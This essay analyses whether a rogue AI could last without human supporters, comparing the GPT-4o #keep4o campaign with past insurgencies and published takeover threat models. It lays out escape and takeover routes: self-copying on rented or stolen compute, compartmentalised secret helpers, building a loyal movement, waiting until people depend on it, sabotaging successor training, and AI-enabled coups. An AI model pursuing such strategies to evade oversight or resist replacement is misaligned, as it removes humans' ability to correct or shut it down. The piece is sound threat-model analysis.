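A rogue AI would want to know how many of a companion's users would do something for it, and the GPT-4o figures allow a rough answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied OpenAI's 0.1 per cent to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's total user base, which is about 800 million according to the campaign's press release, the figure would be about 800,000.

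| Group | People | Per million ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on a given day | 100,000 to 800,000 | 125 to 1,000 |
| Supported the main petition | 23,689 | 30 |
| Posted under #keep4o | 6,270 accounts | 8 |
| Answered the campaign's survey | 645 | 0.8 |
| Cancelled a subscription in protest | Unknown | Unknown |

These groups overlap only partly, since a person could sign the petition without using GPT-4o daily, and one person can run several accounts. The campaigners call the 0.1 per cent figure misleading because most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing and could not choose the model. They are right that the share among paying users must have been higher, but the number of people is the same either way.

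Even cancelling a subscription was a small sacrifice. The Plus plan cost $20 a month, and someone who had paid mainly for GPT-4o lost little by leaving once it was gone. The larger sacrifices were time and embarrassment. Some people worked on the testimonies and the survey for months without pay. They also had to say publicly that they loved a chatbot. Some OpenAI staff made fun of them, and one wrote of the model in November, "I hope it dies soon."

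The #keep4o campaign was small compared with ChatGPT's user base, but its petition had more supporters than the guerrilla group Renamo had fighters to demobilise at the end of its war. However, the campaign's known tactics were all lawful, and most took a few minutes. If one petition supporter in a thousand had been willing to risk prison (an illustrative figure), GPT-4o would have had 24 such people, scattered around the world.

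### Why they wanted it back

Two studies of the posts tried to establish motives. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found signs of a personal relationship with the model in about 27 per cent, dependence on it for work in 13 per cent, and both in 6 per cent. Most of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

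Wu covered eight months and used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to sort the posts. About 40 per cent gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 29 per cent users' rights, while 28 per cent said that nothing else was as good. A post could count towards two reasons. The sorting is still provisional. So far Wu has checked the reasons on a sample of 200 posts, using one human reader and five AI models, and their answers agreed fairly well on the main categories.

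Both studies count posts rather than people, so a few devoted users who posted daily could count for more than hundreds who posted once. Still, both found that personal attachment was the most common single motive, though far from the only one. People often combined attachment with other motives. One petition supporter with a spinal cord injury had started writing again with GPT-4o's help, called it Cleo, and described it as a treasured member of the family.

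Many campaigners were also angry as customers. In 46 per cent of the posts that made demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted the model back. Lai found that people who wrote about losing their choice were more likely to frame their protest in terms of rights. The language of rights appeared in about 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice, and in 16 of the 31 that used words like "forced" or "imposed". Thirty-one posts are too few to establish much, and people who complain of force may also tend to talk about rights. The campaign nevertheless told reporters in a press release that Lai had shown the uprising to be mathematically predictable.

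The campaign is a less worrying precedent than it first appears, because much of it was an ordinary dispute between OpenAI and its angry customers. Customers who demanded a better explanation from the company were not thereby taking an AI's side against humanity.

The authorities should worry more that the attached users treated warnings about the model as insults. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Campaigners replied that such talk stigmatised disabled and neurodivergent people for whom the model was a "cognitive bridge", and 13 per cent of the posts with demands included objections to this kind of labelling. In the persuasion trials, a short warning about a chatbot's motives cut its influence by up to half, but those participants had only just started talking to the chatbot. People who have confided in one for a year may trust it more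 than they trust whoever issues the warning.

A model also doesn't need a plan to gain defenders. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-4o fits that description. People used it because it was pleasant to talk to, and some became unwilling to lose it.

### Personas with messages to spread

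*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published by Adele Lopez in September 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, describes chatbots that took on mystical personas during long conversations. Most of them ran on GPT-4o. According to Lopez, their users posted the personas' manifestos, argued for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. If this account is accurate, people were carrying messages for an AI and helping its persona spread, which is closer to what a rogue AI would need than a petition to keep a model available.

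Lopez found the cases by reading posts on the discussion site Reddit and looking through the histories of the accounts that wrote them. This is a reasonable way to discover a pattern, but it can't reliably show how common the pattern is, because people who quietly lost interest in their persona would leave little trace. A reader of public posts also usually can't tell whether the chatbot or the user suggested the mission, and some of the posters may have been playing a game.

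AI rights have also attracted a few organised supporters. In August 2025 the Guardian reported on the United Foundation of AI Rights (Ufair), which said it was led by three humans and seven AIs. It had grown out of conversations in which GPT-4o appeared to encourage its creation. Ufair wanted to protect AIs from deletion in case any of them was conscious. The Guardian called it a fringe organisation, and Ufair's published aims were peaceful.

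People have also become attached to models from companies other than OpenAI. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that less than two weeks before GPT-5 came out, people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had shut off. One mourner wondered whether everything they had become was due to listening to the model. The event ended with a mock ritual to raise it from the dead, so at least some of those present were partly joking.

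### The possible pool

Surveys suggest that many more people could form such attachments. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, found in spring 2025 that 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion. About half used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for friendship, romance, practising conversation or some other social purpose. These figures measure use rather than loyalty. Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in 2024 and early 2025 also used GPT-4o, but very few joined the campaign.

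Sympathy for AI in general is also fairly common. In a 2025 study, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported that a fifth of American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 per cent wanted to ban its development, so some people must have favoured both. They may have thought that nobody should make a sentient AI, but that one would deserve protection if it existed.

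Public opinion of AI has not improved since then. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. A rogue AI would therefore be looking for a devoted minority in a wary population. An insurgent in that position has some chance, as Renamo's supporters in Erati showed, but those supporters lived together and had an army nearby to protect them.

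### Would one per cent be enough?

One per cent of American adults would be about 2.7 million people, more than three times the higher estimate of GPT-4o's daily users worldwide. Karnofsky's numbers are well beyond anything the campaign showed. They are not absurd as a forecast, since companions are improving and many teenagers are growing up with them. But his argument depends mostly on these people being "loyal", and the campaign gives some idea of how far an AI could rely on that loyalty.

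Karnofsky was right that a relationship can motivate people for longer than an argument. The effects of AI persuasion on political opinions almost disappeared after about ten months. A core of GPT-4o's users were still campaigning after nine months, three months after they lost the model. Unlike a persuaded stranger or a hired arsonist, they also had a stake in the outcome, because their companion would disappear if OpenAI won. The families who received land in Long An had a similar stake.

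Users were attached to a particular persona, though. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a companion. Lai found few people talking about moving their companion to another service, and only 2 per cent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. When an earlier companion app, Soulmate, shut down, its users sometimes tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. GPT-4o's users mostly believed that this was impossible, so they protested instead. Their attachment made them stubborn defenders of GPT-4o, but it gave them no reason to help a different AI, and they might not care at all about one that had escaped from its developers.

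It also gave OpenAI an easy way to satisfy them. The campaign's case file proposes an extra subscription for a frozen copy of GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use and no further updates. It notes that Anthropic had kept an old model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying customers. A government fighting a rogue AI with devoted users could likewise offer them a contained copy with the same personality and memories. Saigon would not let Long An's peasants keep the land the Party had given them, but a company can let people keep their companion while it hunts the escaped version. Some users would insist that only the escaped version was real, but to help it they would have to give up a companion they could talk to safely and risk prison.

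Whoever runs a companion can also change what it says. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users reacted as if their partner had died. OpenAI went further when it began switching models in the middle of emotional conversations, when attachment was likely to be strongest. The #keep4o press release claims that, before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it to describe the move to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese user said in a video funeral for GPT-4o that she had wanted to cancel her subscription, but that the model had asked her to think of its successor as "our child". One case cannot show that the instruction worked, or even that it caused the reply, but it does suggest that a company could use a companion to calm the people who want to defend it.

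This control would matter much less if the rogue AI ran the companion service itself, on computers that its opponents could not find or seize. It could then decide what the companion said and threaten to take it away. It might also impersonate a companion that people had lost. Thousands of GPT-4o's users said publicly that they wanted theirs back, and an AI that could produce a convincing Rui could offer it in exchange for help. But the service would have to stay hidden from the police while remaining open to its users, and any user who grew suspicious could report it.

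Companionship also takes time to build. In a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users, which Wu describes, relationships generally formed gradually as people kept talking, and some users opened up much more than others. An AI can hold millions of such conversations at once, so the need to build relationships gradually would slow it less than it slowed the Party's organisers, but it would still need months without interference.

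Finally, the users lived far apart. The campaign claims supporters in more than 30 countries, and if the 6,270 accounts were spread evenly over 30, each country would have about 200. Users evidently encouraged one another online. But unlike the villagers of Ai Ngai, a user who agreed to hide a computer for an AI would probably have to do it alone, without neighbours who knew or approved.

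## What the cases share, and what an AI could do without people

The Viet Cong, Guevara's band and Renamo all needed recruits, supplies, intelligence and shelter. The people who organised sabotage for Russia and the users who defended GPT-4o needed them too, on a smaller scale. The table shows where each group found these things, and what stopped helpers from leaving or informing. It omits the persuasion trials because their participants at most signed a petition or gave away part of a bonus.

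| | Recruits | Supplies | Intelligence | Shelter | What held helpers in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong in Long An | Poor peasants, later also conscripts and northern soldiers | Taxes, food and labour from villagers | Hamlet organisations | Villages the government could not hold | Land they would lose if the Party lost, neighbours' approval, fear |
| Guevara in Bolivia | Cubans, miners and students, but no peasants | Food bought from farmers, and a city network that broke down | Very little, while local people informed the army | Remote jungle and mountains | Commitment to the cause, though many Bolivians deserted |
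| Renamo in Mozambique | Paid exiles, then mostly abducted people | Sponsors' weapons, villagers' food and labour | Captured farmers, and sentries around its bases | Neighbouring states, then forest bases | Guards, distance from home, and in Erati hostility to Frelimo |
| Saboteurs hired for Russia | People who needed money | A state's budget | Little beyond what the client asked for | Russia and Belarus, for those who got there | Hope of the next payment |
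| Campaign for GPT-4o | Attached users and angry customers | Unpaid time | Public information | None, since OpenAI held the model | Attachment to one persona |

Only the Viet Cong and Renamo kept up a war for years. They treated the population very differently, but both had armed men living close to the people who fed them. Guevara's men were more committed than most of Renamo's, but farmers had no ties to them once they moved on.

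Even so, an AI might succeed without a constituency. In RAND's comparison of 71 insurgencies, governments won nearly every war in which they cut off the insurgents' supplies, and popular support mattered much less. An AI would need sources of help that governments could not cut off.

### Copies, money and network access

An AI can copy itself, which is the closest thing it has to recruiting. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies could run at once. He assumed that training the first AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year, equal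 to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Both numbers are guesses about the 2030s. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of the forecast he relied on. If that estimate is right, the same computers might run only 30 million copies, which is still more than a thousand times the number of fighters Renamo had at the end of its war.

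An escaped AI, though, would have only the computers it could rent or steal. Its copies could write, plan and answer messages day and night, and if it lost 800 of them it could start 800 more, whereas Mao's handbook warned that men were very hard to replace. But it would need somewhere to run them, so an AI that found supplies would also have solved most of its recruiting problem.

An AI could get money by working, trading or stealing. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, expects future insurgents to need less money than their predecessors did and to raise it through cybercrime and anonymous online donations. An AI might need more, because computing is expensive. Governments can freeze accounts, and stolen computing power can be used only until the owner notices.

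An AI could use network access in place of many of the boys with ox carts who watched the roads for Chinese guerrillas. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI models that had escaped their controls roamed the internet for four days in 2026. An AI's pursuers might also struggle to work out who or what they were chasing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

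But an AI on a network learns only what people put there. Investigators could hide their plans from it by meeting in person and writing on paper, whereas an army in China could not stop villagers from seeing its patrols go by. Governments can also use AI to watch people. In *AI and Irregular Warfare*, Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) expected facial recognition and similar tools to make it harder for American forces to operate secretly. An AI's human helpers would have the same difficulty.

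### Machines that belong to somebody

Shelter is harder to replace. Every copy of an AI runs on a machine that stands in a building, draws power and eventually breaks. People own these machines and can switch them off.

Ownership matters less if nobody can find the right machines. Vox points out that large AI models already run across several data centres, and that shutting down a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme remedies: an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to use against the rogue system. The pulse and the shutdown would hurt almost everyone who relies on a computer. An AI spread across ordinary machines would therefore be shielded without needing anyone's sympathy, much as Renamo's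 forest bases were shielded by the rings of civilians it settled around them.

Nobody knows how well this shield would work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Many participants in the RAND exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, the AI in that scenario had already spread across a great many systems, so we cannot learn from the exercise how likely an AI is to get that far.

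Governments could also take the milder step of helping owners find and clean their machines one at a time, rather than wrecking the internet. An owner who does not know that an AI is running on his computer will shelter it only until he finds out. To stay there after that, the AI would need an owner who knowingly left it running.

Machines also need upkeep. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee debated when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep multiplying even if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks they will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

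Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, which better AI would improve. Lee thinks their hands and durability matter at least as much, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow cannot replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. The rapid progress of AI since 2025 supports Cotra's view of the brains, but it does not by itself make motors last longer.

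Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to keep the world's AI systems running. A rogue AI in hiding would not have to win them over, because they keep the power on for everyone and it could use a little of what they produce without their knowledge. Their loyalty would matter only if the AI openly fought the society they worked for, since they could then refuse to serve it.

Cotra adds that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few willing defectors or people acting under threat could be enough. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far, because somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1 per cent of the job that robots can't. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that AIs might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. But such an AI would already have taken over.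 While it was still weak, the people it relied on could report it.

### The argument that an AI could not last

The case that an AI without a constituency could not sustain a long campaign rests on five claims:

1. A rogue AI could not defeat its opponents quickly, so it would have to survive for years while they hunted it.
2. To survive that long, it would need tangible support that it could keep renewing.
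3. Some of this support, shelter above all, would have to come from people who could withdraw it.
4. People keep giving such support at serious risk only if they have a stake in the outcome or if somebody nearby can compel them.
5. A rogue AI would start with no people who had such a stake, could not win enough of them over in time, and could not compel people from a distance.

If all five claims are true, an AI could not fight a long campaign, because it has no constituency.

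The claim about risk does not cover people who do not know whom they are helping, like most of the Leyton arsonists. They need neither a stake nor a guard, at least until they learn the truth.

### Metz's volunteers

Metz argues that future insurgents will not need popular support. In his view, Mao's method worked only in farming countries where land was unequally distributed and the government neglected remote areas, and few such countries remain. He predicts that insurgents will concentrate on weakening and discrediting the state instead of competing for "hearts and minds". He expects them to form networks that give the security forces few targets, and anyone with internet access to be able to take part.

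His example is an imaginary country in 2028 where young people resent an older elite. The insurgency's founders hide behind leaders who exist only as deepfakes, which are realistic computer-generated images and videos. After the founders carry out a few bombings and assassinations by remote control, groups of strangers around the world join in. One group attacks the country's computer systems, another extorts ransoms and shares the money, and others gather intelligence or ridicule the government online. Eventually the government gives young people a share of power because resisting has become too damaging.

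An AI could easily play the part of a leader who does not exist, but the whole campaign depends on sympathy. Some volunteers share the grievance, others are bored or want to impress their friends, and even people who would not help directly come to think the cause is just. Metz does without a friendly majority but still relies on a committed minority, which is most likely to come from the young.

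The insurgents Metz describes could also accept a compromise, whereas a government might have nothing it could safely concede to a rogue AI. He notes that such insurgent networks are hard to destroy but struggle to gather enough power to replace a state. An AI might survive as such a network and still never grow as a protracted strategy requires.

### Secret allies

In Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky thought that AIs could find human allies, perhaps by deceiving or threatening people, or by honestly promising to treat their allies better once the AIs were in charge. The allies would own property and rent servers, so that what he called an "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people and be hard for the authorities to recognise.

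An AI's honest promise to an ally resembles the Party's offer in Long An, because the ally would benefit only if the AI won. But the Party handed over the land first, while the AI's ally would get nothing until the AI won and would have to trust a system that had already escaped its developers. The people most likely to accept are probably those who already expect the AI to win.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem. Suppose n helpers know the secret, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it at some point in the campaign. The chance that none of them reports it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the secret has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with 10 helpers, 37 per cent with 100, and less than 1 per cent with 500. For the AI to have an even chance with 500 helpers, p would have to be about one in 700.

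The number n includes everyone who has ever known the secret. If an AI kept 100 helpers at a time and replaced them all every two years, 500 people would be able to reveal the secret after ten years, roughly the length of a typical insurgency.

Real helpers would not be equally reliable, and this makes secrecy harder. If 99 out of 100 would never talk and one certainly would, the average chance of talking is still 1 per cent, but the secret will get out. Helpers also influence one another. If they tend to stay loyal together or turn together, the secret is safer than the formula implies, although the AI might then lose everyone at once.

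Nobody knows what p would be for a rogue AI's helpers. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated similar probabilities from three real secrets: PRISM, an American surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and unreliable forensic science at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 1 in 4,000 per person per year. A secret shared by 500 people would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting ten years at the lower rate and about a 30 per cent chance at the higher rate.

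Both rates are probably far too low for an AI's helpers. Grimes chose assumptions to favour the conspirators, such as counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM. Government employees may also be punished for revealing secrets, whereas a rogue AI's helpers could be punished for keeping quiet and might be rewarded for talking. But the FBI case suggests that a report is not always enough. One of the bureau's scientists wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The police might also dismiss the first person who told them he worked for an escaped AI.

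An AI could limit the damage by letting each helper know very little. With 50 groups of ten that knew nothing of one another, and p still at 1 per cent, it could expect about 45 groups to remain secret. This would work better for errands than for shelter, because the group that looked after its main computers could do far more harm than the others.

### Territory and open support

Guerrillas can greatly reduce p, the chance that any one villager informs, by controlling territory. Kalyvas argued that this is because an informer needs an army close enough to protect him. If control of a village cut p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a secret shared by 500 villagers would have a 61 per cent chance of being kept, instead of less than 1 per cent.

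An AI could not easily do the same. Its helpers would live under governments that wanted to destroy it, and most could call the police at any time. It could threaten them from a distance but could not stand guard over them, and someone being blackmailed has good reason to ask for protection. Karnofsky thought that AIs already operating drones and other military equipment might be able to defend territory, or strike a deal with a government that would. An AI that managed this would be in a position much like Renamo's with its sponsors, but it would first need the weapons or something the government wanted.

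Secrecy becomes unnecessary when the authorities know about the support and cannot or will not stop it. Officials in Long An knew roughly where the Viet Cong had help, so an informer who confirmed it would have told them little they could use. The campaign for GPT-4o did not need secrecy either, because everything its members did, including petitioning, was legal.

A rogue AI would therefore be safest with either a few dozen secret helpers or a following too large or too lawful to suppress. It would be most vulnerable with hundreds of secret helpers and no open movement to protect them. Guerrillas try to get through this stage in remote areas where the army seldom goes, but Guevara's band failed even there.

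### A movement first

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 essay from the LessWrong forum, describes how an AI might avoid the stage of secret recruitment by building an open movement. It imagines an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but needs a big data centre to run. Its opponents can therefore still shut it down, and they would do so at once if it tried to seize weapons or factories. Its best plan would be to make shutting it down unpopular first and seek physical power later.

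The movement would have different messages for different people. Devotees would see the AI as close to sacred, more practical supporters would see it as a useful economic partner, and the most cynical would conclude that it was going to win anyway. The Party in Long An also made different offers to different classes. Such a movement would be harder to discredit than a cult, because many of its members would have ordinary reasons for belonging.

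The author is very uncertain about the scenario and states its main weaknesses. It requires a long period in which AI is persuasive but cannot yet take over by force. It works best if one AI is far ahead of all the others, because otherwise a rival with a quicker route to power would probably try that first. The essay rates present conditions from 0 to 10, where 10 is most favourable to the threat. It gives a 2 to both the dominance of a single AI and the protection that existing movements give any particular AI.

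The evidence on persuasion is mixed. The essay scores AI's ability to influence people at 3, which looks too low given the trials against debaters and fundraisers. But the essay also argues that an AI could succeed through small, careful steps, and the trial of covert argument, the closest test of that idea, found very little effect. OpenAI retired GPT-4o even though thousands of people openly supported it.

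Karnofsky described a gentler version in the 80,000 Hours interview. An AI could befriend many people and tell them that it had no privacy or property and was treated unfairly. If it later defied its developers, its friends might see this as a protest. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, expected companies to train their models not to say such things. Karnofsky replied that the training might only make AIs keep quiet while they made friends, until many of them spoke out at once. He wanted people to watch for such followings and to treat AI systems well enough that the complaint would be less convincing.

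### Waiting until people depend on it

Karnofsky also questioned whether an AI would need to fight a long campaign. He told 80,000 Hours that the ideal strategy for an AI not yet strong enough to win might be to "do absolutely nothing". The AI would be as honest and helpful as possible, and people would put it in charge of more and more and keep making it more capable. By the time it acted, it might be writing nearly everyone's code.

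Such an AI would rely on people's dependence on it instead of their sympathy. A company that runs on an AI has a reason to keep it switched on even if nobody there likes it, just as a farmer in Long An had a reason to keep the landlord away whatever he thought of communism. The AI would not need to hide, and its customers would have no crime to report. Data centres would provide power and repairs as part of their normal business, so the AI would have shelter for as long as it behaved well.

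Wiblin objected that developers might replace the AI before its chance came, and that it could not be sure later models would share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this might give the AI a deadline. It would then have a reason to interfere with the training of its successors, which he thought was probably the danger people should worry about most.

GPT-4o's history supports Wiblin's objection, since OpenAI could remove it without losing much once most users had moved to newer models. Businesses need a capable AI, but usually not a particular one. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* gives a score of 8 to the idea that shutting down or severely restricting AI in general is unthinkable, but only 2 to the protection of any one AI. Dependence would save a particular system only if replacing it took a long time or if its replacements had the same aims.

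An attack would also destroy the trust the strategy depends on. Karnofsky thinks a biological weapon would be one of an AI's worst choices, because it would make people angry and alert without putting the AI in control. Even if they didn't shut it off, they would use it less and watch it more closely. Guerrillas can gain weapons and sometimes recruits by attacking a post, but an AI in this position would mostly lose by attacking.

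An AI that waits is not yet a rogue AI, since its developers can still test it, retrain it or switch it off. Waiting is therefore a way to avoid a guerrilla war, but it offers little help to an AI that has escaped and is being hunted.

### Coups without supporters

A coup is much quicker than an insurgency and usually begins inside the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could let someone stage a coup without winning human supporters. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, but a leader would no longer need their cooperation if machines could do all their jobs. The leader would not need to control the whole army either, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other units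 from intervening.

Forethought is mainly concerned about human leaders, and describes four ways one might gain control of military AI. The command structure might give one person too much authority, the developer might build in hidden loyalties, someone might hack the systems, or someone might secretly build a new force. Hidden loyalties could pass from one generation of AI to the next if AI systems trained their successors. Karnofsky expects a waiting AI to look for a chance to do that training. Forethought accepts that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and then lose power to them.

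An AI that gained power in this way would need neither a constituency nor a long campaign, but the conditions are demanding. Forethought's April 2025 report considers AI far more capable than the systems of that time, including robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. AI has since become much better at intellectual work, but somebody would still have to build, pay for and deploy the robots. Hacking, hidden loyalties and a faulty command structure would help the AI only if a state had already put autonomous systems into its armed forces.

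Officials would deploy military machines only if they trusted the AI inside them, so a coup is a much better option for an AI that has waited than for one the government is hunting. An escaped AI could try to hack the government's machines or build its own. To build them, it would, like guerrillas, need a place to work where nobody would report it.
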